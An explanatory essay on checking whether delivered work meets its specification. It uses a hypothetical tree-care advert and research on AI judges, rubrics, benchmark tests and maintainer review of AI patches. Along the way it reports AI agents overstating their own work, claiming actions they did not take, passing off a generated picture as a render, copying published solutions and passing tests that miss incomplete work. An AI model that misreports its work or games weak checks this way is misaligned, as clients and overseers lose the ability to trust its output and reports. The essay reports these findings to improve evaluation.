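The assessor uses the fourth version because she can apply it on the day of delivery. She can still use the safety gear, the greeting and the clearing up as reasons for her forecast, as long as they don't replace it.

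### Requirements left out, added or replaced

A rubric can omit something the client asked for. The shorter version of the tree-care brief lists subjects and style features but leaves out trust in the brand. An assessor who built her rubric from that list would check the lettering and the colours and overlook trust. Filling in the rubric would not expose the mistake, because every line would have an answer. She would have to go back to the full brief to find what was missing.

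A rubric can also *add* requirements the client never set. *Co-Director* (2026), a paper on generating video stories with AI, includes instructions for an AI judge of advertisements. The judge receives a logo, a product image and six points: the brand, the product, and the target viewer's gender, age, location and interest. It must then penalise flat or standard lighting on the product, split-screen logos and long stretches of text before the closing logo, none of which is among the six points.

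Somebody who made an advertisement from the six points alone could lose marks for breaking these rules without ever having seen them. On the Skyline film, the animator could even lose marks for flat lighting by following the brief, since flat design uses little light and shade. The rules may still be sound advice about advertising, and a researcher is free to set their own standard for a benchmark.

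The third fault is *substitution*, in which an easier requirement that can be measured replaces one that must be judged, as "fully insured" replaced trust. It is easy to miss because the rubric still has a line labelled "trust". *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents working for simulated users with their own needs, describes a check that invites this mistake. A program examines the agent's closing report to the user for the right bullet points, the right labels and a maximum of 180 words. It gave the correct answer in all 133 prepared trials, including ten in which the evidence was missing and the correct answer was "unresolved", but Wang and colleagues warn that these results do not show that the program can tell whether the report is true. The Australian officials who sent Deloitte a list of broken links and wrong page numbers were doing a similar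 check.

### How a weighted total passes a failed film

Even a rubric with the right criteria can give the wrong verdict if the assessor adds up the scores. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, describe a tool that helps writers build rubrics and has an AI model score their drafts. Each criterion has a weight w, in per cent, and a level s from 1 to L, where L is the top level. The total is

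(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / L.

In one example, four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25. If a draft is rated at levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, its total score is (75 + 40 + 90 + 75) / 5 = 56 out of 100.

Suppose Skyline's criteria have weights of 20 each for trust and process, 15 each for style and for pictures that fit the words, 10 each for the recording and safe working, and 5 each for length and transitions. If the animator replaces the client's recording with a new narration but does everything else superbly, the film gets level 1 for the recording and level 5 for the rest, for a total of (90 × 5 + 10 × 1) / 5 = 92. With a pass mark of 70, the film passes even though the animator ignored the only file the client supplied.

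Giving the recording a heavier weight would not solve the problem. If a film gets the lowest of five levels on one criterion and the highest on all the others, its total is 100 − 0.8w, where w is the weight of the failed criterion. The total falls below 70 only if w exceeds 37.5. At most two criteria can have weights that large, and Skyline has seven essential ones.

The remedy is to leave the essential criteria out of the total score. A film meets the specification only if it passes all of them, and the total can then help rank the films that do. Each mistaken "fail" on an essential criterion then does more harm, because one is enough to reject good work.

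AI judges sometimes count how many rubric items a response passes, even when the rubric marks some items as essential. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a response had to name a real NFL quarterback and be a screenplay. One response was a screenplay about an invented player. The other named a real quarterback but placed him in college football, and was not a screenplay. The judge noted that both failed the NFL requirement, then chose the first because it met four of the five items. Counting is defensible when a judge must pick one of two flawed responses, but if the question had been whether either response met the specification, the answer would have been no for both.

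### Rubrics written by AI models

An AI judge can write its own rubric and then apply it. Zhang and colleagues compared AI-written rubrics with rubrics written by people. They took 1,147 requests from existing datasets, each with two responses and a record of which one people preferred. They kept pairs that would be hard to judge, for example because the worse response sounded more confident or was at least one and a half times as long as the better one.

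For each request, two annotators independently wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping the criteria both annotators agreed on and removing anything subjective or ambiguous. Most rubrics had four to six items. AI judges then picked the better of two responses with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written rubric. Random guessing would be right half the time.

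| AI judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

The seven judges in this comparison were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. Human evaluators also did worse with model-written rubrics. On a random sample of 100 pairs, they chose the preferred response 61% of the time with rubrics written by a Gemini model, compared with 92% with human-written ones. This is strong evidence that the problem was mainly the criteria rather than who applied them.

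To find out how much the models had missed, Zhang and colleagues calculated *rubric recall*, the share of the human-written criteria for a request that match at least one criterion on the model's list. Five methods of generating rubrics had average recalls between 26% and 54%. The method with the highest recall started from broad criteria that people had written.

Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call this the hallucination rate, which is a little harsh, since an unmatched criterion could be a sensible one that the annotators left out. The recall figures are rough because of how the criteria were matched. A model's criterion did not count if it was noticeably vaguer than the human one, and another AI model did the matching, agreeing with human experts on 79% of a sample of 200.

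In one example of low recall, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric left that out and had a criterion for the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3% to one that asked. If a model filled the gaps in Skyline's brief the same way, it might invent an audience for the film and then check whether the film suited that audience.

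These results concern written responses, and choosing the better of two is a different task from deciding whether one is good enough. Newer models may also write better rubrics, but more computing did not help the ones in the study. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at about 57% even when it generated as many as 32 rubrics, but reached 75% with only two human-written items. For now, it seems reasonable to let a model draft a rubric if someone who knows what the client wants checks it against the brief for missing requirements and for criteria the brief doesn't call for.

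### Whether the maker ever received the requirement

Suppose the owner tells a sales manager that the crew must look local. The manager leaves this requirement out of the animator's instructions, but it appears in the assessor's rubric. The film then fails a criterion that the animator knew nothing about.

Wang and colleagues separate three properties that a single "fail" verdict does not distinguish. *Specification coverage* means that the fixed specification contains the task information it should. *Delivery fidelity* means that the information reaches the agent unchanged and when it is due. *Fulfilment* means that the agent does what it was told to do. In the Skyline example, coverage is fine but delivery has failed. The client still has a film without a local-looking crew, but we can infer little from that about the animator's skill. Wang and colleagues likewise treat a missing delivery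 as a fault in the evaluation, and fault the agent only for failing to meet a requirement that was delivered.

Evaluators can check coverage and delivery separately. For 64 tasks from one collection, Wang and colleagues confirmed that the stored pieces of each task reproduced the original description, apart from spacing. In 60 past trials from another collection, they found the complete original problem report, word for word, in the user's second message. Such checks show that the text arrived but do not guarantee that the agent understood it.

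Showing that work fulfils its brief takes evidence beyond passing software tests. In 1,962 complete records, the agents' code passed the original tests 874 times, but in 179 of those cases (about 20%) the work failed the simulated user's other requirements. In one failed handover, an agent told a manager that its tests had passed but did not describe, scenario by scenario, what a user would do and see. Some of the 179 verdicts may be wrong because AI judges contributed to them.

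Coverage is harder to establish for a real client than for a simulated user. A simulated user has only the requirements the researchers wrote down, so the researchers can check coverage by comparing two texts. Skyline's owner may want something he has never told anybody, and the only way to find out is to ask him.

### How far a judgement can be divided

In *CAPE*, which presents a method for training AI models on requirements written as checkable rules, Ball (2025) argues that most requirements that look subjective become objective once the context is fixed. "Good customer service" is vague in general, but for a particular company he divides it into four checks: the agent must acknowledge the problem before offering solutions, offer to pass the case on when the customer seems frustrated, check availability before promising a timetable, and ask whether the customer is satisfied before closing.

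Ball is right that a check can require understanding and still have a correct answer. For example, finding an invalid step in a proof takes more than matching patterns, but the step is invalid whatever anyone prefers. He goes too far when he concludes that a requirement is verifiable whenever there is a fact about whether it was met. Homeowners either will or won't trust Skyline more after seeing the film, but nobody can observe that at delivery. The four service checks are also incomplete, because an agent could pass them all and still send the customer the wrong part.

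Ball claims that 89% of the production issues in his case studies were objectively verifiable and cites his experiments as evidence, but the experiments section contains no such count. He does not report how many issues there were, who classified them, what rule they followed or whether anyone repeated the classification independently. Elsewhere in the paper, he applies the same 89% to "deployment requirements", which are not the same as production issues. A company's known failures are not a fair sample of its requirements, because staff will report a drug that is missing from the approved list but may never report that a document was dull.

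The missing details matter because whether a complaint about service counts as verifiable depends on whether the four checks capture good service, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks the checks leave out the most important part would not count the complaint as verifiable. Ball's annotators agreed more often when he made the questions more specific, but this turned "Is this good medical advice?" into a question about approved drugs and contraindications.

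His training experiments covered arithmetic, code, citations, arguments and proofs. He acknowledges that he did not test creative writing, leaves beauty, originality and humour to people's preferences, and warns that a model might follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The 89% therefore can't be used to estimate how much of an advertising brief an assessor could turn into checks.

The education researcher Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that preset criteria cannot capture expert judgement. Suppose the cartoon crew in the Skyline film wear helmets, greet the customer and clear up, but grin while a branch crushes her fence. A rubric that checked those three items instead of trust would pass the film, because its author did not anticipate the grin. The assessor could add a criterion about damage to property, but it would not catch a later film in which the crew whisper behind the customer's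 back.

An expert's overall impression can't replace criteria, because if she says only that a scene "doesn't work", the client has nothing to examine. Once she mentions the grin and the fence, other people can look at the scene and decide whether she is right.

The human evaluators' 92% in RubricBench suggests that a short list can capture much of what people care about, at least when they compare two written responses. But a reviewer had already removed the criteria that seemed subjective, and the experiment did not test whether any list was complete. For the Skyline film, it makes sense to divide the brief only where the parts keep the client's meaning, and to include at least one criterion, such as trust, that nobody can judge without watching the whole film.

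### Criteria revised after delivery

Shreya Shankar and colleagues found in 2024 that people revise their criteria after seeing outputs. Bai and colleagues cite research on this "criteria drift", in which evaluators add, split and rewrite criteria as they see more work, and designed their tool so that users can keep refining a rubric. That suits a writer who is improving her own draft, because nobody else has to meet a new criterion. But Skyline's animator accepted a brief for a fee, and he could lose that fee if a criterion is added after delivery.

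An assessor can revise the criteria after seeing the work and still use them to judge conformance, provided the requirement behind the revision already existed when the work was made. Suppose the assessor forgot to include safe working, then notices a climber without a helmet. If the trade expected helmets before anyone drew the film, adding the criterion corrects an omission, and the film fails. Suppose instead that the owner watches the film and decides his dog should be in it. Neither the brief nor custom called for a dog, so leaving it out is not a failure to conform, though he can pay for a change or put the dog in his next brief.

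Many revisions will be harder to classify. After watching the film, the owner might insist that homeowners will trust the firm only if they see the crew's names. He may be explaining what he always meant by "builds trust", or he may have just thought of it. The assessor could show the brief and the proposed criterion to someone who knows the trade but has not seen the film, and ask whether the brief required names. RubricBench's annotators similarly wrote their criteria before they saw any response. The test isn't perfect, because a requirement can seem obvious once somebody has suggested it.

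The difficulty mostly disappears under terms like Thomas Cranage's, where only the client's honest satisfaction counts, because any fault the client names afterwards only helps to explain his reaction.

Revealing a requirement late is also different from inventing it late. In PersonaCodeBench, simulated users reveal some requirements partway through a session, but the researchers fixed the criteria for meeting them beforehand, and the agent has a chance to respond. When Wang and colleagues gave one model all the requirements at the start, it completed the task and satisfied the user in 20% of cases, compared with 19% when it learned of them gradually. This was a single run, so it doesn't show that timing never matters. An animator who first hears about the crew's names after delivery needs a comparable chance to revise the film.

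Whoever changes the rubric should keep the original, date the change and record the reason. The assessor can then give a verdict under each version. If the film passes under the original but fails under the revision, the client and the animator can see that they disagree about the added criterion, and can argue about whether the brief required it.

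## What tests, inspection and work records can show

Once the client and the animator agree on the criteria, the assessor needs evidence for each one. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out delegated digital work, lists answers, finished files, the workspace and records of the work as sources of evidence. For the Skyline film, the assessor could check different lines of the brief by reading the running time, opening the project file, watching the film, looking through the drafts or reading the animator's covering note.

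| Evidence | What it bears on | What it cannot show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A partial test, such as reading the running time | The property the test measures, in the cases it includes | Whether the work meets the rest of the brief | People take a pass as a verdict on the whole work |
| Inspection of the files | What the files contain and how the maker built them | How the work behaves, or how it affects people | An attractive picture can hide a broken source file |
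| Use, such as watching the whole film with the sound on | Behaviour in the situations the assessor tries | Rare situations and long-term effects | The assessor tries only easy cases, or damages the work by trying it |
| A record of the work | Which sources the maker opened and which steps the maker took | Whether the result is right | A careful process can still produce the wrong thing |
| The producer's own account | What the producer intended, assumed and left undone | Whether the account is true | Readers mistake confidence for evidence |

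### Tests that cover part of the brief

A software test gives a program an input and compares the result with an expected answer. A pass shows that the program gave the expected answer for that input. It is weaker evidence that the program handles untested inputs correctly, and no evidence that it meets requirements the tests don't cover.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined how much official tests miss by deliberately damaging correct solutions to tasks from several AI benchmarks and running the benchmarks' own tests on the results. For DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the researchers removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks. For 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the official test checked only the database, which the correct outcome left unchanged, so an agent that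 did nothing would have received full marks. In a third benchmark, a program for checking customer transactions compared only five totals, so it passed a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

These tests missed faults in things they were meant to check. Tests also leave out requirements that are hard to express in code, such as whether the next programmer can understand a change. To find out how much these omissions matter, someone has to give work that passed its tests to the people who would use or maintain it.

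### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published such a comparison in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. An AI model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and a program runs tests on it. In the real projects, a patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to merge.

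METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the problem reports. METR did not tell them who had written each patch, and asked them to review it as they would in real life and either accept it or request changes. In its main analysis, METR assumed that a maintainer would have rejected any patch that failed the automated tests.

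The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people. Their projects had already merged all 47, but METR did not tell the maintainers this, and they accepted only 68%. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so roughly half of the ones they rejected needed only finishing work.

METR treats the 68% as a measure of noise in the reviewers' decisions. Some rejections may have other causes, because standards can change after a project merges a patch and the reviewers lacked some of their usual tools. Whatever the cause, one maintainer's request for changes is fairly weak evidence that a patch falls below the standard the project has applied in practice.

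To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even on the adjusted figures, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

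METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the model in the example between 43% and 63%. The unadjusted gap is larger and does not depend on the 68%. METR also tried a more lenient standard that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and again found scores roughly half as high as the automated ones.

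The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection, apart from a few they did not document:

- The patch did not solve the reported problem, or its solution had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Poor quality is the least surprising reason for rejecting a patch that passed the tests, since the tests never measured it. A patch that passes without solving the problem is more worrying, because the tests were supposed to catch that. The mix of reasons also varied between models. Claude 4 Opus had far fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more that passed and were rejected only for quality, so its acceptance rate was hardly higher. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

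An automated test can also reject good work. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problem reports, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the 27. This only weakly supports the assumption that failed patches were rightly rejected, because METR did not choose the patches at random, and even a random sample with one error in 27 would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 19%.

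METR notes several limits to the study. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after feedback, so the study does not show that the models could not produce acceptable work. The reviewers could not run the project's automated checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches or guessed which ones came from AI. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR also helped the models by removing leftover debugging files and asking reviewers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to deal with either.

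The gap also differed between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, nobody can tell whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter maintainer. Subtracting 24 points from any other test score as a general correction would be a mistake.

The study followed a smaller pilot from August 2025. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed,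 while the original programmers took 1.3 hours per task. Those figures are rough, because METR's staff did not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

### Opening the files

One commission in the Remote Labor Index was to redesign a bathroom. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders, which are computer-made pictures of the finished room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture and a malformed 3D model of the room with no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator rather than rendering it from the 3D model.

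Designers normally make a render from a 3D model, so the bath in the picture has the same size and position as in the model, and a client can use the picture to judge whether there is room to open the door. An image generator can produce a convincing bathroom that would not fit between the client's walls, so the client can judge style and mood from GPT-5.5's picture but very little about the design. The 3D file is evidence about the design, but the client can't judge from it whether the finished room will look inviting.

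According to the Center's summary of the brief, the client asked for renders of the redesigned bathroom and did not mention a 3D file. A picture can't show a redesign that nobody has worked out, so an attractive picture alone doesn't meet that request, though a supplier might argue that it does. An assessor who opened only the picture would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because finding it required opening the 3D project in suitable software and examining the shapes.

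In a spreadsheet, a total that someone typed in looks identical to one that a formula calculates, until one of the inputs changes. The difference may not matter if the client wants only a printed page, but it determines whether the spreadsheet meets its specification if the client wants to update the figures every month.

Inspection can also miss faults, particularly when the inspector reads a file without running it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe an official test for a survival analysis, a statistical study of how long patients live. The test searched the analysis script for five text patterns but never ran it. A single line that the program would never execute could satisfy all five, and the test passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers.

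How much an assessor learns from finding nothing wrong depends on how likely the inspection was to reveal a fault. Suppose half of all files of a given type contain a serious fault and the inspector never raises a false alarm. If she would notice nine in ten of these faults, a clean inspection lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to about 9%. If she would notice only one in ten, the chance is still about 47%. "I looked through it and it seemed fine" could describe either inspection, so she should record which files she opened, what software she used and what she looked for.

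### Using the work as its user would

Some requirements concern what happens when somebody uses the work, so the assessor has to use it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents VisualBench, a set of 18 commissions including games, 3D scenes, an animated poster and a working spreadsheet. Human raters received each brief with a short list of things to try.

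A rater can test the spreadsheet for faults that a screenshot could not reveal. The rater types 5 into one cell, a formula that doubles it into a second, and a formula that adds 1 to the doubled number into a third. The cells should show 5, 10 and 11. When the rater changes the 5 to a 7, the other two should change automatically to 14 and 15. The rater then divides by zero, makes two cells refer to each other, and reloads the page to check whether the data is still there.

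The first items on the lists usually cover whether the maker delivered the right sort of thing. For a picture of a desk, the rater first checks the lamp, the mug and the books, and if they are wrong, good lighting doesn't count. The rater plays the video and looks at the shadows only after that. This order stops polish from making up for a missing essential, as it could in a weighted total.

Faulty work can pass tests that use only easy cases. In one of the scientific tasks that Zhang, Bai and colleagues used, an agent had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files included a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. One AI-written check ran the program on signals from an undamaged plate and tested only whether each result was a valid position, so the placeholder passed. A better check altered the signals to imitate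 damage at three known points and required the program to locate each one to within 3 cm. The placeholder failed this check, and the genuine solution passed.

Using the work can also damage it. In the study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, an agent set up a server that published web pages from two branches of a code repository. When asked to recheck its work, the agent uploaded test pages to both branches and left them there, and the delivered server failed. In a comparison run, the agent cleaned up after testing, and the server passed. An assessor should therefore test a copy where possible, and otherwise undo any changes made during testing.

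Testing the Skyline film in use means watching it all the way through with the sound on, preferably on the kind of screen customers will use. This shows whether the pictures keep up with the voice, though an assessor who has read the brief may watch more attentively than a homeowner would.

### Who should run the checks

The producer can run such checks before delivery, or somebody else can. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared 17 ways of organising this, using seven AI models and about 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. In 13 of the designs, the agent that did the work also checked it, prompted by an instruction at the start, a reminder along the way or a request when it tried to finish. In the other four, a separate AI model acted as a critic. It started afresh with the task and the agent's changes, ran the deliverable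 and sent its findings back for repair, but was not allowed to alter the work.

The table gives the average change from a baseline with none of these prompts or reviews. For the two coding benchmarks, it is the change in the percentage of tasks solved. For VisualBench, it is the net preference of raters who compared two versions without knowing which was which.

| Who checked, and when | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | VisualBench |
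| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The producer, told at the start to check | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | −3.2 |
| The producer, reminded during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | −3.2 |
| The producer, asked again on finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | +2.7 |
| A separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | +13.2 to +23.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, sending finished work back to its producer sometimes helped nearly as much as the critic did. But the designs that simply rejected the work raised the cost by about 50% or more over the baseline, while the critic raised it by at most 25%.

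The critics were useful largely because they tried things the producers had not thought of. One producer had to write a search pattern that finds dates in lines containing an internet address. It tested the pattern and declared the job done. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern missed it. Another producer translated an old accounting program into Python and tested it on valid and invalid transactions. The critic tried a payment larger than the balance, and the new program wrote a minus sign that the old one left out, which made the record one character too long. In both cases the producer fixed the fault and passed the official tests.

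These results are good evidence that an independent check improves work. They are weaker evidence about whether to believe the critic when it approves something, because the study scored the final work and not the critic's verdicts. After one objection, the standard design accepted the next version without another review. Much of the average gain on VisualBench also came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, whose net preference rose by 71 to 92 points. The other six models gained about 4 to 13 points on average.

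### Checks written before the work exists

An assessor who writes the checks after seeing the work may unintentionally test the things the work does well. *Veritas* describes a system that avoids this by writing a checking program from only the task description and the starting files, without access to any attempt at the task or a reference solution.

The system gives an AI agent three kinds of help. The first is a list of exactly what evidence the program will have when it runs. If nothing on the list can show whether the work meets a requirement, the agent must declare that requirement unchecked. The second is a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and law, which supplies obligations that a task may leave unstated. The third is a set of nine general principles for avoiding common mistakes. For example, the check must fail an attempt that does nothing and pass a correct attempt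 that looks different from the expected solution.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the resulting programs with those from seven ordinary coding agents, all running the same AI model. They measured agreement with the official verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and counted a missing verdict as a mistake.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of the seven others |
| --- | --- | --- |
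| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science (scientific tasks) | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but by less than 0.09 on each, and two runs of another system differed by 0.083 even with identical settings. With one of three other AI models, the order reversed on the three benchmarks that could be compared. Most of the attempts were artificial, such as a correct solution with one file corrupted, and real mistakes may be harder to detect.

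On Terminal-Bench, the programs that Veritas wrote erred mostly by rejecting good work. They accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, though they rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing. The official tests more often erred by accepting bad work. Someone who writes a check in advance has to anticipate every good answer, and her check will tend to reject any she misses. A failed check of this kind is a reason to look at the work again before rejecting it.

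The rule about unchecked requirements would also help a human assessor. She can report that the Skyline film's length and recording meet the brief, present her view on trust as a forecast, and note that nobody has checked the effect on homeowners.

### Records of how the work was made

A work record can include drafts, notes, search histories, messages and, for an AI agent, a log of every command it ran. It matters most when the specification covers how the work is done. A client might want a lawyer to search every appeal decision since 2020, or a consultant to interview ten tenants and keep their names confidential. The lawyer's memo may look the same whether or not the lawyer did the search, so the record is the best available evidence of it.

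A record can also show something that isn't visible in the finished work. In its 2025 pilot, METR discovered that the agent had sometimes found the human programmer's solution online. A copied patch could pass every test and look excellent, but the log showed where it came from, and METR excluded those runs. The copying would matter to a client who ordered original work, though it might not matter to one who only wanted the bug fixed.

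When work relies on sources, the assessor can use the record to decide what to check first. If the log for a report shows that nobody opened a court judgment that the report quotes, she should start with that quotation. A quotation may still be wrong even if the log shows that somebody opened the judgment, because people and AI systems can both misread a document.

A sound process doesn't prove that the result meets the specification. In a run of the date-finding task without a critic, the log ends with all 39 of the agent's own tests passing, but the pattern still failed the official test. Nor does carelessness prove that the work is wrong, since a hurried animator can still get the film right. How much a client can reasonably infer from a good process depends on how often it has produced conforming work before.

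When the final state of the work can answer a question, it should outweigh the record of how the work was done. Zhang, Bai and colleagues build this into Veritas, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, and only the database shows whether it did. In one of their cases, a bank customer gave her date of birth and address when the agent asked for them. The researchers deleted the step in which the agent logged the identity check and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. A checking program written by an ordinary coding agent passed this version because the conversation contained a date of birth. Veritas's program failed it, in line with the official verdict, because it found no entry for the check in the bank's database. Some requirements, however, leave no trace in the final state. If an agent must ask the customer to confirm before it issues a refund,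 only the conversation can show whether it asked first.

It is unclear whether an assessor should always read the record. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave some critics the agent's full log as well as the task and the changes. They also had some critics base their checks on the task alone, and others partly on the agent's assumptions and claims.

| Basis for the critic's checks | Materials | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
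| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task | Changes only | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| The task | Changes and full log | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| The task and the agent's claims | Changes only | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| The task and the agent's claims | Changes and full log | +8.4 | +6.1 |

With the log, gains were larger on Terminal-Bench and results were mixed on SWE-bench Verified, but there were so few tasks that some of these differences could be chance. On VisualBench, critics with the log did worse, with a net preference of 13.2 points against 21.2 without it. When the instructions required both groups to look at the rendered work, the difference shrank to about 2 points. Perhaps critics who had a long log to read spent less effort examining the work itself. An assessor can guard against this by examining the deliverable first, then using the log to answer any remaining questions.

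### The producer's own account

Suppliers usually send a message with the work, saying what they did and that it is ready. This is weak evidence that the work meets its specification, because a supplier who has missed a fault will sincerely report that there is none. AI agents seem particularly prone to this. The Center for AI Safety found that they tend to be overoptimistic about their own output and rarely look at it critically, so it added a separate critic to its test set-up. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that agents working without reminders made a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their rounds of editing, before editing again or stopping.

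Confident wording adds nothing to this evidence, though it can sway an AI judge. An animator's statement "I have verified that the pictures match the voiceover" becomes useful when she adds that she played the film at half speed and noted when each service is named and when it first appears. The assessor can then repeat two or three of those timings, relying on her own observations and using the message only to save time.

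The producer's account is more informative about things only the producer knows. The animator may explain that she took "about 60 seconds" to allow 66, or that she couldn't tell whether Skyline grinds out stumps or digs them out, and guessed. In either case the client learns of a decision to confirm or reject, though the explanation doesn't prove that she chose correctly. An admission that something is missing also deserves more weight than a claim that everything is there, because the supplier usually has something to lose by admitting it.

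A client can ask for this kind of account in the brief. It would list the supplier's assumptions, the checks run and their results, and anything the supplier could not check. A supplier can still leave things out, and a blank under "could not check" may mean only that nobody thought about it. Skyline's animator should at least list trust under that heading.

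## Scoring criteria, comparing works and deciding on acceptance

Suppose the assessor has watched the Skyline film, opened the project file and written down what she found. Her verdict depends on what the client asks. He might ask whether the film meets each criterion in the rubric, whether it is better than another animator's version, or whether a reasonable client would accept it. These questions can have different answers even if she makes no mistakes.

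### How the answers can differ

Suppose quality is a single number from 0 to 100, and a reasonable client would accept any film rated 60 or more. The assessor rates an AI model's film and a professional's reference work, both made for the same brief.

| AI model's film | Reference work | Is the film better? | Would the client accept it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 80 | No | Yes |
| 55 | 50 | Yes | No |
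| 85 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 80 | No | No |

The film rated 70 loses to its reference but is still acceptable, because the client needs only a 60. The film rated 55 beats its reference, but both it and the reference fall below 60.

Let a be the film's rating, r the reference's rating and t the acceptance threshold. A comparison tests whether a > r, and an acceptance decision tests whether a ≥ t. The two answers can differ only when both works meet the threshold or both fall below it, because if only one meets it, that work also has the higher rating.

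If the client knows that the reference conforms, a film that beats it must therefore conform too, but a film that loses to it might still be acceptable.

Even winning a comparison is less conclusive for real work, which has several requirements and no single rating. A work can win because it is well drawn even if it leaves out the client's recording, just as a high score for drawing can offset that omission in a weighted total.

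Checking the criteria one by one would catch the missing recording, but it can still pass work that isn't good enough. In early trials for the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for each project and found that a deliverable could technically satisfy the rubric yet fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They dropped the rubrics and asked evaluators for an overall judgement with written reasons.

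| Question | What the client learns | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the film meet each criterion? | Which listed requirements it meets and misses | Anything the rubric leaves out |
| Which of two films is better? | Which one to choose | Whether either is good enough |
| Would a reasonable client accept it? | Whether it counts as finished work | What is wrong with it, unless the assessor gives reasons |

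### Lawyers try scoring and comparing

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people compare two things more reliably than they give either one an absolute value. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for legal work in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. They took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The tasks included rewriting an indemnity clause in the client's favour and drafting questions for prospective jurors. Each task had an expert-written rubric that awarded points for substance, structure and style and deducted points for faults such as invented material.

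To find out which method worked better, the researchers needed legal work whose order of quality they knew without using either method. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 50 versions of each task at each of three levels, excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions specified the level in six respects: depth of analysis, attention to exact wording, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity.

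Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then assessed the results. For each task, a lawyer received one work from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or picked the better work in each pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
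| Rate at which single judgements favoured the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation between two orderings is 1 when they match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when one is random. With only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5. An average of 0.908 is equivalent to one such swap in five or six of the 30 tasks, with the rest in the intended order. The rubrics' 0.150 is only slightly better than a random order.

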